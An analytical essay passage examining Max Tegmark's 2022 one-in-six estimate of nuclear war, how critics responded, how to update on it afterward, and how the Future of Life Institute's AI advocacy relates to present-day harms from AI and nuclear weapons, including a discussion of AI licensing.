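FLI's president, Max Tegmark, gave an alarming estimate of nuclear risk in the eighth month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Why I think there’s a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear* war, posted on LessWrong on 8 October 2022, he multiplied three probabilities:

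| Step | Tegmark's estimate | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 30% | Both sides escalate when they fear losing, and neither seems ready to compromise |
| NATO answers with a conventional strike on Russia | 80% | Western leaders have already promised a forceful response |
| The fighting grows into all-out nuclear war | 70% | Past near misses suggest both sides are better at escalating than at stopping |

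The result was 16.8%, or about one in six. The first step was the most controversial. Tegmark thought there was less than a 10% chance that Vladimir Putin would accept outright defeat without first using a nuclear weapon, because defeat would almost certainly lead to his overthrow. He also thought the West was very unlikely to let Russia keep everything it had annexed. That left compromise or nuclear use, and he considered compromise about twice as likely.

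Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently put the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine at 5–9%. With their range and his other two figures, Tegmark would have got about 3–5%. His estimate was therefore high largely because of one judgement about what Putin would do.

Readers challenged that judgement by pointing to Saddam Hussein, who stayed in power after fighting Iran to a stalemate and after a coalition drove him out of Kuwait. Tegmark replied that the Argentine junta fell after losing the Falklands War, but he admitted that the Gulf War was an important counterexample and said he would consider lowering the 30%. One critic thought that Putin had perhaps a 20% chance of losing office if he withdrew to the pre-war lines and a much higher chance if he tried to start a nuclear war with NATO, which would make withdrawal the safer choice for him.

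A reader with a Polish perspective objected to what Tegmark wanted governments to do, arguing that if nuclear threats won Russia any territory, every dictator would learn to make them and Poland would need its own bomb. Someone else pointed out that this could be true without making the estimate wrong, because refusing to give in to blackmail might prevent later wars and still raise the chance of one now. Tegmark denied that he was recommending appeasement and listed steps that he thought would calm the situation without concessions, such as ending nuclear threats and the shelling of the Zaporizhzhia power plant.

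No nuclear war followed, which is only weak evidence against Tegmark's estimate, because he gave that outcome an 83% chance. Someone who began equally unsure whether the true chance of war was Tegmark's 17% or a more conventional 3% should now put about 54% on the lower figure. The absence of any nuclear use in Ukraine is a little more informative. Someone equally unsure whether the chance of such use was 30% or 7% should now put about 57% on the lower figure.

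A forecaster who made many such predictions would be easier to judge. If someone gave one-in-six odds of nuclear war in each of 20 crises, and those odds were accurate, the chance of all 20 passing peacefully would be less than 3%. Tegmark made one estimate and did not say when the danger would end, so nobody can score it properly.

The public may be less patient. Futurism and other outlets reported the figure, and most people who remember it will remember that no war came. Even an accurate one-in-six warning will look like a false alarm five times out of six. FLI's case about AI also depends on small or uncertain probabilities of disaster, so a sceptic could use the nuclear estimate against it. It would be fairer to ask whether each argument is sound, since the estimate about Putin is not evidence about how neural networks behave.

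The Future of Life Institute's open letter on nuclear escalation was circulating on LessWrong within a month. It did not repeat the one-in-six figure and was more careful about nuclear winter. Tegmark had written that Xia and colleagues estimated it would kill about 99% of Americans, Europeans, Russians and Chinese, but the signatories said only that nobody could rule this out.

The letter's demands closely followed Tegmark's list of steps. A commenter had already objected that Western governments had condemned many of these things, and that words without action would change little. The clause on atrocity propaganda might also have lost FLI the goodwill of governments helping Ukraine, since investigators were still documenting real atrocities. However, the same sentence also condemned real atrocities.

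Lasting damage to FLI's work on AI is hard to find. Its pause letter began collecting signatures less than five months later and ended up with more than 30 times as many as the Ukraine letter. Some European officials may have thought less of FLI, but the European Union still passed the broad AI law FLI had asked for.

### People already harmed

Critics of the pause letter objected that it drew attention away from people AI was already hurting in ways that don't threaten humanity's survival. These people may have lost a job to AI, been refused a loan because of a biased program, or found a fake sexual image of themselves online.

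The same complaint applies to nuclear weapons. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have lived with injuries, illness and grief since 1945, and tests later exposed people in the Marshall Islands, Kazakhstan, Nevada and elsewhere to fallout. The US Congress did not agree to compensate people downwind of the Nevada tests until 1990, and did not include people who lived near the first test, in New Mexico, until 2025. If nuclear weapons matter only because they might end civilisation, there is no reason to clean up a test site, and someone who strictly followed Bostrom's "maxipok" rule would spend the money elsewhere.

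Nuclear campaigners had some success when they put survivors first. In 2013 and 2014, supporters of the ban treaty built their case at three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, where survivors spoke.

People who worry about extinction often reply that the same remedies can deal with present and future harms. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a letter on AI licensing, calling for three US policies to address both. FLI also runs projects on deepfakes and on support for people who lose their jobs to AI. These projects show that one organisation can work on both kinds of harm, but they are not examples of a shared remedy because each deals with a separate harm.

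Licensing AI models could protect people now and perhaps reduce a much larger danger later. A government could require a licence for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and refuse one until the developer had tested the model for dangerous behaviour. In the same review, the regulator could check whether a large chatbot helped people make weapons and whether it encouraged a suicidal teenager to self-harm.

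But the licence would not protect many of today's victims. People can make deepfakes with small programs on a home computer, and a bank can discriminate with software much simpler than a chatbot. If the government lowered the threshold far enough to cover these, the regulator would have to examine thousands of ordinary programs and would have less time for the few most powerful ones. Rules about how people use AI, such as a right to challenge an automated decision, would help these victims more, but would do little to stop someone building a superintelligence. Campaigners should therefore present licensing as a shared remedy only for harms from the largest models.

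Nuclear history has a similar example of a policy that protected people from immediate harm but did little about the larger danger. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This greatly reduced fallout, but they continued testing underground, and the world's arsenals kept growing for more than 20 years.

The ban treaty is meant to address both, but it puts much of the burden of helping victims on the countries where they live. Kazakhstan has joined, so it must help people on its territory who were harmed by Soviet tests. Russia has not joined and owes them nothing under the treaty. The nuclear-armed states could still pay for medical care and clean-up without joining, and asking them to do so would be much easier than asking them to disarm.
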